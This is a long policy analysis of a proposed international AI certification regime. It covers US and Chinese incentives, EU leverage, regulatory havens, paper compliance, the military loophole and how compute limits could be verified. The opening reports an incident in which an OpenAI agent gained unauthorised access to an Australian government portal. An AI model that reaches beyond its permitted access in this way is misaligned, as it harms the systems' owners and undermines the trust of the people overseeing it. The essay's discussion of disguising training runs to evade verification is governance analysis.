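Recent AI accidents have crossed borders. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). If a Chinese company's agent broke into an American hospital network, US regulators would have little power over the developer. The US would be safer if a competent Chinese regulator had checked the system first.

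The United States could enjoy the safety that comes from China's membership without joining itself, so this safety belongs in B only if American membership makes Chinese membership more likely. Suppose Chinese restraint is worth 20 to the United States, and American membership raises the chance of it from 10% to 50%. Joining then adds 8 to B. Small countries have almost no influence of this kind, but each frontier state may have a great deal over the other.

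A country's own AI rules can reduce the additional cost of certification. Compliance costs 10 in the ten-state example, so a country whose rules already imposed 7 of that would bear only another 3. China has required security assessments for many public generative AI services since 2023. California has required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026.

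Domestic AI rules may overlap less with an international standard than they appear to. China's assessments examine political content closely, and that work would not count towards a safety certificate. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge US state AI laws that conflicted with his policy, so California's rules may not last. A treaty would make such rules harder to repeal, which would appeal to their supporters but not their opponents.

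States with frontier AI do not want terrorists to use AI to make a biological weapon. The Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that rivals can cooperate to keep dangerous technology from everyone else, and a certification regime could do the same by restricting the release of model weights.

A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would affect the United States and China differently. Chinese companies reach many foreign users by giving their models away, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to models they host. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University responded to Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown by pointing out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. The ban would make both countries safer, but it would also give the United States a commercial advantage and reduce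 China's influence abroad. China would lose less if the ban covered only models that had failed a test for weapons-related abilities.

A frontier state might join because members choose the tests and thresholds, and it could push for the ones its companies already use. Yet a powerful state can sometimes get its way without joining. In 1982 the Reagan administration refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea because of its rules on deep-seabed mining. In 1994 other governments agreed to change those rules, largely to meet American objections, and the United States still has not joined. If other governments wanted American membership badly enough, the United States could bargain over an AI standard from outside for years.

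### Europe's market

Foreign markets give a frontier state a reason to join only if the buyers' governments set conditions on sales. The European Union is the most likely to do so. It has few frontier developers, so it would give up little strategic advantage by accepting strict rules, and it already regulates the companies that sell AI to Europeans. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

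Europe's power to set rules for AI developers depends on how much its market is worth to them. A developer that earns a fifth of its profits in Europe will accept a rule that costs it 3% of its total profits, but will leave if the rule costs 30%. Europe can therefore require testing and documentation much more easily than it can require a company to stop training larger models.

AI companies have complied with some European regulatory demands and resisted others. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service about a month later after giving users more information and control over their data. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but Meta refused. Meta had also withheld one of its multimodal models from Europe in 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty.

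The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for companies' habit of following EU rules worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. Rules about how a developer trains a model should spread this way, since the developer will not want to train the model twice. Rules about how customers use the model spread less easily, because a company can turn off a feature in one region.

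The EU's AI Act puts conditions on companies, and a careful American developer can meet them whatever its government does. Jurisdictional certification would need a different kind of European law. Data protection law provides a precedent. The European Commission decides whether a foreign country's rules protect Europeans' personal data adequately, and if they do, companies can send data there without extra safeguards.

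The EU has applied this system to the United States. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two arrangements for transferring data there, in 2015 and 2020, partly because of American surveillance. In October 2022, partly to help American companies do business in Europe, President Biden ordered new limits on intelligence gathering and created a way for Europeans to complain. The Commission approved a third arrangement the following year.

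The same case shows how reluctant the EU is to fail the United States. The Commission approved the American system three times, twice after a court had struck down its previous approval. Companies could also keep sending data under special contracts while the dispute continued. An AI certifier might face similar pressure to pass the largest supplier, especially if European hospitals and banks depended on its models.

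### What companies ask for

AI companies lobby for and against regulation, and sometimes the same company does both. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. OpenAI was also lobbying European officials to lighten the AI Act's burden on general-purpose systems. A company can sincerely want regulation and still try to reduce its own share of the cost.

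Large companies can often afford to comply with rules that would ruin a smaller competitor. If a licence costs $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $200 million spends 25%. The high thresholds that Trager and colleagues propose would spare most small developers, but would still make it harder for a new company to reach the frontier.

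In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower frontier development. Leicht says the industry has not settled what that would mean. A slowdown could limit what models can do, computing power, or the share of a company's resources that goes into building new systems instead of running existing ones. He adds that almost as much risk would remain if even one major developer refused to take part. Some people think the US government could use antitrust law to stop companies from agreeing to slow down. Companies that want to slow down therefore have a reason to ask for binding rules, at home and abroad.

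Amodei has called for AI regulation more insistently than most. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. According to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, his proposals have met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

Opponents of AI regulation in the United States are well funded. Leading the Future, a political group that supports candidates who favour light rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. A US president who wanted to join a certification regime would find allies in only part of the industry.

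Chipmakers' position on certification would depend on who was allowed to buy their chips. Transformer's *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again* quotes Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, as hoping to "get more advanced chips into China". Nvidia could gain from a regime that certified China, because it might reopen the Chinese market, but would lose from a club of democracies that made the current controls permanent.

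### How the United States has acted

American officials have consistently rejected international control of AI. Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. On 19 November 2026, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to "US opposes globalist regulation of AI" (*Hürriyet Daily News*, 2026). He has repeatedly warned that such rules could hold the country back in its race with China.

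IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House press pool reports, describes Trump as opposing "robust" regulation, where the other version of his remarks has "globalist" regulation. The difference matters because a president who objects only to globalist rules could still accept strict American ones. In both versions, he said the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

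At home, his government has been more willing to intervene than this language suggests. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from the two models, citing undefined national security concerns. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. The Lawfare analysis of these events calls the result a licensing system in practice.

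The administration is therefore willing to delay products and reduce companies' sales when it makes the decision itself, so the cost of testing before release (C) cannot be prohibitive. But the Anthropic order restricted who could use the models without stopping the company from developing better ones. This makes it good evidence that the United States wants to keep powerful capabilities from foreigners, but weak evidence that it would accept limits on American research.

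The informal system would also be hard to certify. An auditor would need a published standard, a legal basis and records of how officials applied them. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). To be certified, the government would have to give up some of the secrecy and discretion it evidently values.

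US chip policy shows how much the government fears China's progress. Days before Trump's Shenzhen speech, his government moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026). If it had wanted to reward safe practices, it would have made at least some access depend on them.

Yet the United States still sells China some advanced chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, objected that allowing those sales directly contradicted the government's aim of technological preeminence. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* describes the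 policy as "auctioning access to the highest bidder".

In Grieco's terms, these sales suggest that k is high but not unlimited. A government that cared only about its lead over China would not sell China H200s at any price. If the US government will give up some of its lead for money, it might give up some for safety too, but advocates would have to persuade officials, who do not yet find safety as tangible as revenue.

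American preferences can also change. The Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections, and a new Congress might be more interested in a licensing law. A formal treaty would still need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president could join by executive agreement instead, but the next president could leave just as easily, which would make other members reluctant to build a regime around American participation.

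### How China has acted

Chinese leaders speak much more warmly about global rules than President Trump does. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards, and in Shenzhen he urged the United States and China to coordinate against AI security risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These calls commit China to little. It has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization without announcing any safety duties for members, and has not offered to let foreign auditors judge its regulators.

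China's response to a proposal that required real sacrifices was hostile. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, China's foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering. According to Stan, the commerce ministry called his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The ministry treated a chief executive's essay almost as if it were American policy.

The essay had given China reason for suspicion by asking Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, observed that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while seeking to widen the American lead. On those terms, China would slow down, receive no chips in return and remain behind, so its refusal is weak evidence of how it would respond to a more balanced offer.

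Singer expects China's position to soften if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. The tone improved sooner, when Xi told Trump, less than two weeks after the ministries' attacks, that the two sides could exchange views on AI's risks and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". Xi asked for talks but did not offer to slow anything down.

Goldstein and Salib think the United States should be ready to threaten China with sharp trade restrictions to win its agreement to a mutual deal. This threat would be more credible than one from a group of small countries. But when the United States imposed tariffs in 2025, China responded by restricting rare earth exports, and the two governments then agreed a truce. A new threat might also end in a truce, without any agreement on AI.

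Better access to chips might persuade China more easily, depending on what was offered. Transformer reports that China was pushing the US to end export controls on advanced memory chips, which China needs to make its own AI chips. But Bessent has seen few Chinese orders for the H200 and attributes this to China's efforts to build a domestic industry. He has an interest in making the controls look effective, but CNAS also stresses Beijing's drive for self-reliance.

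If both accounts are right, China values components that would end its dependence on foreign chips more than it values the chips themselves, but the United States would least like to supply those components. A certificate that only brought the right to buy Nvidia chips might therefore be worth less to Beijing than China's shortage of computing power would suggest.

### What the two have agreed

The United States and China have made three limited agreements on AI. In the first, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) recounts.

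| Meeting | What the two sides accepted | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | How either side would check |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | Which incidents count, and what each side must tell the other |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military actions, by the American account | What counts as major, and how either side would check |

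Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the summit with making the two countries' approach to AI more pragmatic. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the new consultation channels would achieve.

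After the September summit, the White House and China's State Council described the dialogue and the incident channel in almost identical terms. The main difference was that the White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The two governments planned their next exchange for November. They have committed to having a way to talk, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

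Even the US-China agreement to set up an AI safety channel suggests that each government thinks an AI accident in the other's country could harm it or be mistaken for an attack. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs from the summit, though analysts valued working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

Earlier hotlines give reasons for both hope and caution. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set one up in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later, but they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. A hotline is also useless if one side won't answer, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

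The Shenzhen understanding is less well documented. Bessent told CNBC that both presidents wanted humans involved in any major military operation. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. According to EconoTimes, the Chinese foreign ministry's account has both leaders calling for cooperation on AI but includes no specific safety mechanism.

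A certification regime for civilian AI would not cover military decisions. The two governments' promise not to let a machine start a war is still informative about what they want, because neither gives up much by making it. Bessent said the promise had nothing to do with their competition. The new American chip rule took effect on the day the presidents met.

The two governments have so far cooperated where L is close to zero and competed elsewhere. Incident reporting and common tests for weapons-related abilities are therefore the most promising subjects for certification, and limits on training are the least promising. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests the two governments could begin by defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research.

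Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), so tariffs may take up much of the meeting. An agreed list of incidents that each side must report within a fixed time would be a stronger sign of willingness than another statement of principle, because each government would sometimes have to admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival.

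## How havens and paper compliance could undermine certification

A certification regime could fail to make AI much safer even if both the United States and China joined. Developers might move their work to a state that had stayed outside, or a member might pass the required laws and never enforce them. Either state would be free-riding on the others' restraint, but the member would do so less openly and would keep the trust that comes with a certificate.

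### How activity leaks to a haven

Leakage is the movement of regulated activity to places where the rules do not apply. In AI, licensing would raise a developer's costs in a member state, and the developer would probably respond by renting computing power in an uncertified state or opening a laboratory there. The host government would gain jobs and tax revenue. Companies in the haven would skip the testing, release models sooner and charge less. Companies that stayed in member states would lose customers and ask their own governments to relax the rules.

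The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, expects lobbying from firms in both member and non-member states. Firms in member states would resent being undercut, while firms elsewhere would oppose their governments joining because they could profit from going further than members allow. Members would also have to pay to monitor non-members, and that cost is heaviest when the regime is new and few members share it.

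Lobbying could also spread the rules. Trager and colleagues note that a firm under strict regulation may want its foreign competitors to face the same rules, and that this may be one reason American industry supported the Montreal Protocol. Whether a firm lobbies for stricter rules abroad or lighter ones at home probably depends on which government it thinks is more likely to change its position. American companies might ask Washington to put pressure on a haven if they thought the pressure would work, but otherwise they would do better to ask for lighter rules at home.

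In the ten-state example, each member's restraint is worth 3 to every state. If two-fifths of the risky work moves to an outsider instead of stopping, that value falls to 1.8. Four members would then get 7.2 each, less than the 10 each gives up, so their group would collapse. Restraint would leave members better off only in a group of six or more. A group of four could survive only if no more than about 17% of the risky work moved.

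Climate policy gives a rough comparison. Branger and Quirion (2014) reviewed 25 studies and found that if a group of countries cut carbon emissions, increases elsewhere, known as leakage, would offset an average of 14% of the reduction. AI work could move more easily than steelmaking, because a developer can rent a foreign data centre without building anything.

Hosting the displaced business gives a haven another reason to stay out. If that business is worth 5, the haven loses 12 by joining instead of 7, and it takes bans from nine members instead of five to make it join. The last state outside might be the hardest to recruit, since it would have all the displaced business to itself.

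Companies can encourage this by sharing their gains with the host country, as Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold explain in *AI regulation*. By their account, Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, and the jobs and exports they brought gave it a reason to keep catering to them while other EU countries bore the costs. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched Ireland's incentives.

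### What keeps developers in place

Lancieri and colleagues write that a company facing a costly rule can comply, leave the market, or evade the rule by moving the activity abroad while still selling to the same customers. Evasion is easier with digital products because nothing has to pass through a port. Google, for example, scanned books in the United States, where it could claim fair use, and showed the results to Europeans, whose copyright law did not apply to the scanning. A developer could similarly train a model abroad and sell access to it at home.

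Evasion still seems fairly rare, partly because governments can extend their rules to conduct abroad. After an American appeals court ruled that Microsoft could withhold emails stored in Europe from the FBI, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which extended such demands to data that American companies store abroad. Under the preamble to the EU's AI Act, companies selling general-purpose models in Europe should follow EU copyright rules wherever they trained the model. A certified state could require its companies to license large training runs anywhere in the world. This would stop a developer from avoiding the rules by renting computers abroad, but not if it also moved its headquarters.

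A frontier developer moving to a haven would need chips, electricity, staff and customers there. If members controlled the chip supply, the haven's existing chips would lose value as they wore out and became obsolete. Many small countries could not supply enough electricity. Iceland has cheap power, but a one-gigawatt data centre would use more than two-fifths of the electricity it generates. The Gulf states have the energy and the money, and Abu Dhabi plans a five-gigawatt campus, but they depend on the United States for chips.

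Few researchers can advance the frontier, so a developer could not easily replace those who refused to move. But for the same reason, a few defectors could help a haven a great deal. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would therefore make it illegal for members' citizens and companies to assist banned research anywhere. An import ban would also remove much of the profit from relocating by cutting off customers.

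These limits apply mainly to companies training the largest models. Fine-tuning (adapting an existing model with further training) typically takes less than 1% of the computing power of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A small team could therefore fine-tune a model almost anywhere.

### What AI companies have done so far

AI companies have usually responded to regulation by delaying products rather than moving. Google launched its chatbot Bard in 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back new AI features in the EU, citing competition rules, and released them the following spring. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold attribute such delays by Apple and Meta to legal uncertainty. Little development left Europe, since these companies did most of it elsewhere.

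The American export order of June 2026 was a harsher test. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) recounts that Anthropic could not quickly separate its users by nationality, so it disabled the affected models for everyone. A later letter exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic obeyed and stayed in the United States, but the disruption was brief, and a permanent limit on training would have given the company a much stronger reason to leave.

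Computing power has moved more readily. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, largely because of their electricity use, and resumed in 2022. Builders turned to Johor, across the strait in Malaysia, which became one of the region's fastest-growing data-centre markets. Chinese developers have rented Nvidia chips abroad to get around American export controls. In March 2025, four engineers from one Chinese company reportedly flew to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives and used the data to train a model on rented servers.

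At least one AI company, the agent developer Manus, has moved its headquarters to another country. It left China for Singapore in 2025, reportedly in part because of American limits on investing in Chinese AI. When Meta agreed to buy Manus that December, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese export rules. A company that moves abroad may therefore still be subject to its home government's rules.

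None of these companies was fleeing safety rules. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that developers burdened by safety audits may move to laxer jurisdictions, but gives no example of one that has. No government has yet imposed safety rules costly enough to show whether a frontier developer would move abroad.

An AI developer that moved to avoid certification might well choose the United States. Lancieri and colleagues interpret President Trump's January 2025 order, which rescinded several safety measures, as an invitation to move there. A small haven would have to assemble chips, power, staff and customers, but the United States already has them all. If it stayed outside the regime, a chip ban could not cut off the supply to developers there.

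### Certificates without enforcement

A government that wanted a certificate with little effort would copy the model law and open a regulator with a small staff and no laboratory. The regulator would approve every licence, rely on the companies' own tests and give notice before each inspection. An auditor who read only the files would find no problems.

This is paper compliance, which *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) treats as one of the two usual ways certification fails. The other is that people carry out the requirements faithfully but the programme still misses its goal. For example, an AI regulator could strictly enforce a computing threshold that no longer covered the dangerous models.

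Paper compliance can last for years, as it did at the French company PIP, which filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system. TÜV announced its visits in advance and examined records instead of implants, so PIP could hide the evidence. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The IAIO would be a step further from the product than TÜV was, because it would audit the regulator that audits the company.

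An auditor could look for signs that officials use their powers, such as refused licences, surprise inspections and the discovery of problems that companies had not reported. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* takes this approach to grading countries' rules for AI agents. A country cannot reach the top two of its five tiers without regulatory action, however complete its rules are. But a government could fine a few small foreign firms to look active, and a regulator whose companies behaved well would have little action to show. Auditors would therefore also need to re-examine some licences themselves.

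### Auditors with reasons to be lenient

Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared his agency's inspections to those of a lift company. If the building's owner did the inspecting, he said, "maybe there wouldn't be the same credibility". Trager and colleagues quote him to support letting the IAIO monitor firms for states that want it. But frontier states, which matter most, would inspect their own firms, so their inspections might lack the credibility Blix described.

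The IAIO's auditors could have an incentive to overlook problems because they would depend on governments for access and money. Officials who review one another's countries may also be lenient in the hope of similar treatment.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests a partial remedy. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and their factories reduced pollution. An AI certifier could likewise assign auditors at random, pay them from a central fund and send second teams to check their work.

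Honest auditors would not help if the organisation's board ignored them. In European data protection, other regulators can intervene when one is too lenient. Lancieri and colleagues say technology companies captured the Irish privacy regulator to prevent it from enforcing EU law. But in 2023 a board of European regulators overruled Ireland's plan not to fine Meta over its data transfers to the United States, and Meta was fined €1.2 billion. That board had binding legal powers, which frontier states would be reluctant to give an IAIO.

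### The military loophole

Because the IAIO proposal covers only civilian AI, a government could escape the rules by taking over a project, classifying the training run, transferring the data centre to the defence ministry and barring the civilian regulator. The state could keep its certificate, because the regulator would still be enforcing every civilian rule.

Many states already have such exemptions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exclusions for defence and national security recur across the jurisdictions it covers, with the EU's AI Act as the clearest case. Governments often don't publish the rules for exempt systems, so researchers cannot tell a secret rule from no rule, and a certifier would have the same difficulty.

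The political scientist Justinas Lingevičius says in Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* that the Act's exemption leaves military AI "largely outside regulation". Because the same model can serve civilian and military customers, a government could plausibly call almost any frontier project military.

Cost limits how often governments would develop frontier models in secret. A company recovers the expense of a frontier model by selling access to it, and a secret project would have few customers besides the state. The Atlantic Council also doubts that defence exemptions can insulate armed forces from civilian rules, because those rules shape the market that armed forces buy from. This argument is persuasive for ordinary purchases, but a government that expected a decisive military advantage might pay for its own supply.

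Nuclear safeguards offer a way to narrow the loophole. States without nuclear weapons may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for uses such as submarine reactors, but they must tell the IAEA how much they have withdrawn, and inspections resume when the material returns to civilian use. An AI agreement could similarly require each state to declare how many chips its exempt facilities hold, but not how they use them. If a state moved 200,000 chips to its military list, its rivals would know about the move. The agreement could also require any model trained under the exemption to pass civilian tests before anyone sold it.

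### When cheating pays

A member that considers cheating has to weigh what it would gain against the risk of getting caught. Cheating pays when

G > p × F

where G is the gain from cheating, p is the chance that the certifier detects it and acts, and F is the penalty.

Suppose all ten states in the running example have joined, and one secretly stops restraining its developers. Its gain from cheating, G, is 7, the same as its gain from leaving a regime without bans. If the certifier withdraws the state's certificate, the state loses 13.5 from bans by the other nine. Cheating is therefore worthwhile if p, the chance of losing the certificate, is below about 52%. If the bans lasted twice as long and the loss were 27, a 26% chance of losing the certificate would be enough to deter the state.

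Leniency lowers p, the chance that a cheat loses its certificate, just as poor inspection does. If auditors catch 80% of cheats but the board withdraws the certificate in only half of those cases, p is 40%. The expected penalty falls to 5.4, which is again less than the gain from cheating.

For a frontier state, the gain from cheating may be too large for any trade penalty to offset. If a secret project could bring a strategic lead worth 40, the state would go ahead even if it were certain to lose 13.5 from the resulting bans. Inspectors could still deter the state if they were sure to expose the project early enough for rivals to respond before it had yielded more than 10, because the state would then lose at least 3.5 overall. Inspections of small states therefore need a high enough chance of finding violations, and inspections of frontier states also need to find them quickly.

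### What a certifier could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how to locate AI computing power, confirm that known computers are not carrying out a large training run, and confirm that reported model tests are genuine. The table roughly summarizes how well inspectors could answer these and related questions.

| Question | Most practical evidence | Main weakness |
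|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Sales records, chip registries, inspections | Smuggled chips and old stocks |
| Is there a large data centre? | Electricity use, heat, satellite images | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Is it training a model? | Billing records, software that recognises training | Operators may disguise their work |
| How large was the training run? | The developer's own figures | No secure meter on the chips to confirm them |
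| Are the test results genuine? | Repeating the tests under supervision | Inspectors need access to the model that customers actually use |

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think verification is practical because frontier training requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Their proposed treaty, also from MIRI, is far stricter than the IAIO's rules. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, for which the IAIO would require a licence, and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility, whereas the IAIO would leave data centres with up to 1,000 chips unlicensed.

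An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. If developers achieve 40% of that, 1,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, while 16 chips would need about five years. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, close to the largest so far, would take 100,000 of these chips more than nine months. A certifier could therefore expect to notice a data centre large enough to train a frontier model, but it could easily miss one capable of training a model that was at the frontier a few years ago.

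Recognising what a data centre is doing is harder than finding it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software can identify AI training with 95% accuracy when operators cooperate, but that nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Suppose one data centre in a hundred were secretly training a model, and the software were right 95% of the time both about those that were and about those that were not. About five in six of its alarms would still be false, and inspectors would have to follow up every alarm.

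A developer can also hide a large training run by splitting it into smaller ones. The same paper cites a calculation that the developers of BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, could have disguised its training as 58 separate runs of 10²² FLOP each. Cloud companies would have to share information to notice the pattern. Meters built into chips would help, but they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. The paper concludes that the mechanisms an AI treaty most needs are the least mature.

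If such chips existed, inspectors could test samples for tampering. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if 1,000 devices were compromised, examining one device in a thousand would give a 63% chance of finding at least one of them. By the same formula, the chance would be only about 10% if 100 were compromised. Sampling would therefore discourage large-scale cheating on training, but it would probably miss a single compromised device, which might be enough to steal a finished model.

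Chip controls do not stop progress in algorithms, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors could check limits on research itself. Inspectors could monitor the computing power researchers need to test their ideas and the few people who can advance the frontier. As AI systems take over more of the research, watching those people will reveal less.

Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, arguing that frontier development can be constrained in ways that others can verify and independently audit. That seems right for licensing, testing and reporting if developers and their governments cooperate, but it is much less certain if a government is trying to hide a project. The EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to confirm the computing figures that their own developers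 report, so an IAIO would have little to build on.

### Weak standards and wide membership

A certifier could avoid most of these problems by asking for very little. Governments would join readily and have no reason to cheat, and the regime could report nearly perfect compliance.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that such figures offer little reassurance, because states often comply when treaties ask for little more than they would have done anyway. They were responding to scholars who had observed that states usually keep their treaties, and who blamed most violations on ambiguous rules or lack of capacity rather than deliberate cheating. Downs and his co-authors defined a treaty's depth as how much it requires states to change from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties make cheating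 more tempting, so they need stronger enforcement.

The ten-state example shows the effect. In each row below, all ten states have joined, and a state that loses its certificate faces a penalty of 13.5.

| Standard | Cost to each state | Each state's net gain if all comply | Gain from cheating | Chance of detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules every state already follows | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
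| Basic reporting and registration | 2 | 8 | 1 | 7% |
| Basic duties plus strict licensing | 10 | 20 | 7 | 52% |
| Tighter limits, worth 5 to every state | 25 | 25 | 20 | Certain detection would not be enough |

The tightest standard would do the most good if everyone obeyed it, but nobody would have a reason to.

In *Consensus Treaties* (2002), Barrett found a similar trade-off between depth and participation. He showed that countries might prefer an agreement that requires less of everyone to one that requires more of a few. In the example, four states accepting the strict duties produce the same combined payoff, 80, as ten states accepting the basic ones. The broad agreement shares the gains equally, while under the narrow one most of them go to states outside it.

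The shallowest plausible AI certificate would require a state to have some form of government access to frontier models before release, safety plans published by developers, and a channel for reporting incidents. The United States, China and the EU could probably all qualify with minor changes, which would give the regime an impressive membership without changing any training run.

Such a certificate would still have some value if it stopped governments from abandoning rules they already had. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report on their training, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A certificate that only required states to keep existing rules would have required nothing new of the United States in 2024, but a great deal a year later. The standard would have become deeper, as Downs and his co-authors define depth, even though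 its text had stayed the same.

An agreement that starts with modest requirements can also become stricter, as the Montreal Protocol did. Cheap substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals helped in that case. An AI regime would have no equivalent, so its founders would need to include a schedule for tightening the standard, and a frontier state might refuse to sign because of it.

### How much free-riding a regime can bear

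The answer depends mainly on whether a harm adds up across developers, as fraud does, or whether any single developer could cause it. The table assumes ten developers of equal size and no harm from those that follow the rules.

| Developers outside the rules | Share of fraud remaining | Yearly chance of disaster if each has a 2% chance | Yearly chance of disaster if each has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
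| 10 | 100% | 18% | Nearly 100% |
| 5 | 50% | 10% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 90% |

If each of ten careless developers has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, restraining nine of them removes most of the danger. Free-riding then weakens the regime gradually, much as it weakens efforts against fraud. If each has a 90% chance, restraining nine achieves little until the tenth is restrained too.

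The MIRI Technical Governance Team believes that building superintelligence with present methods would be fatal no matter who did it, so it says one careless project could make everyone else's sacrifice useless. Someone who thinks the risk is a few percent could support an incomplete regime as a large improvement. They may disagree about whether such a regime is worth having even if they agree on what a certifier can do.

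The time a regime gains also depends on who stays out. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. A regime could therefore tolerate many outsiders with few chips, as long as none became a base for developers from elsewhere. But a regime meant to prevent a catastrophe could tolerate an uncommitted frontier state for only a few months.

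Members that stockpile chips and then leave are a special danger. The MIRI team's draft would require a departing state to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters. A state leaving to join a race would have a strong reason to refuse, so the other members would have to be ready to act before the year was over.

A frontier state that joins the regime and cheats could do more damage than one that stays out. Rivals watch an outsider and plan for what it might do, but they may slow their own developers because they trust a member's certificate. The IAIO could reasonably give a small state with doubtful enforcement a provisional certificate and send help. It would be safer to withhold a frontier state's certificate until the auditors were satisfied, even at the risk of losing that state.
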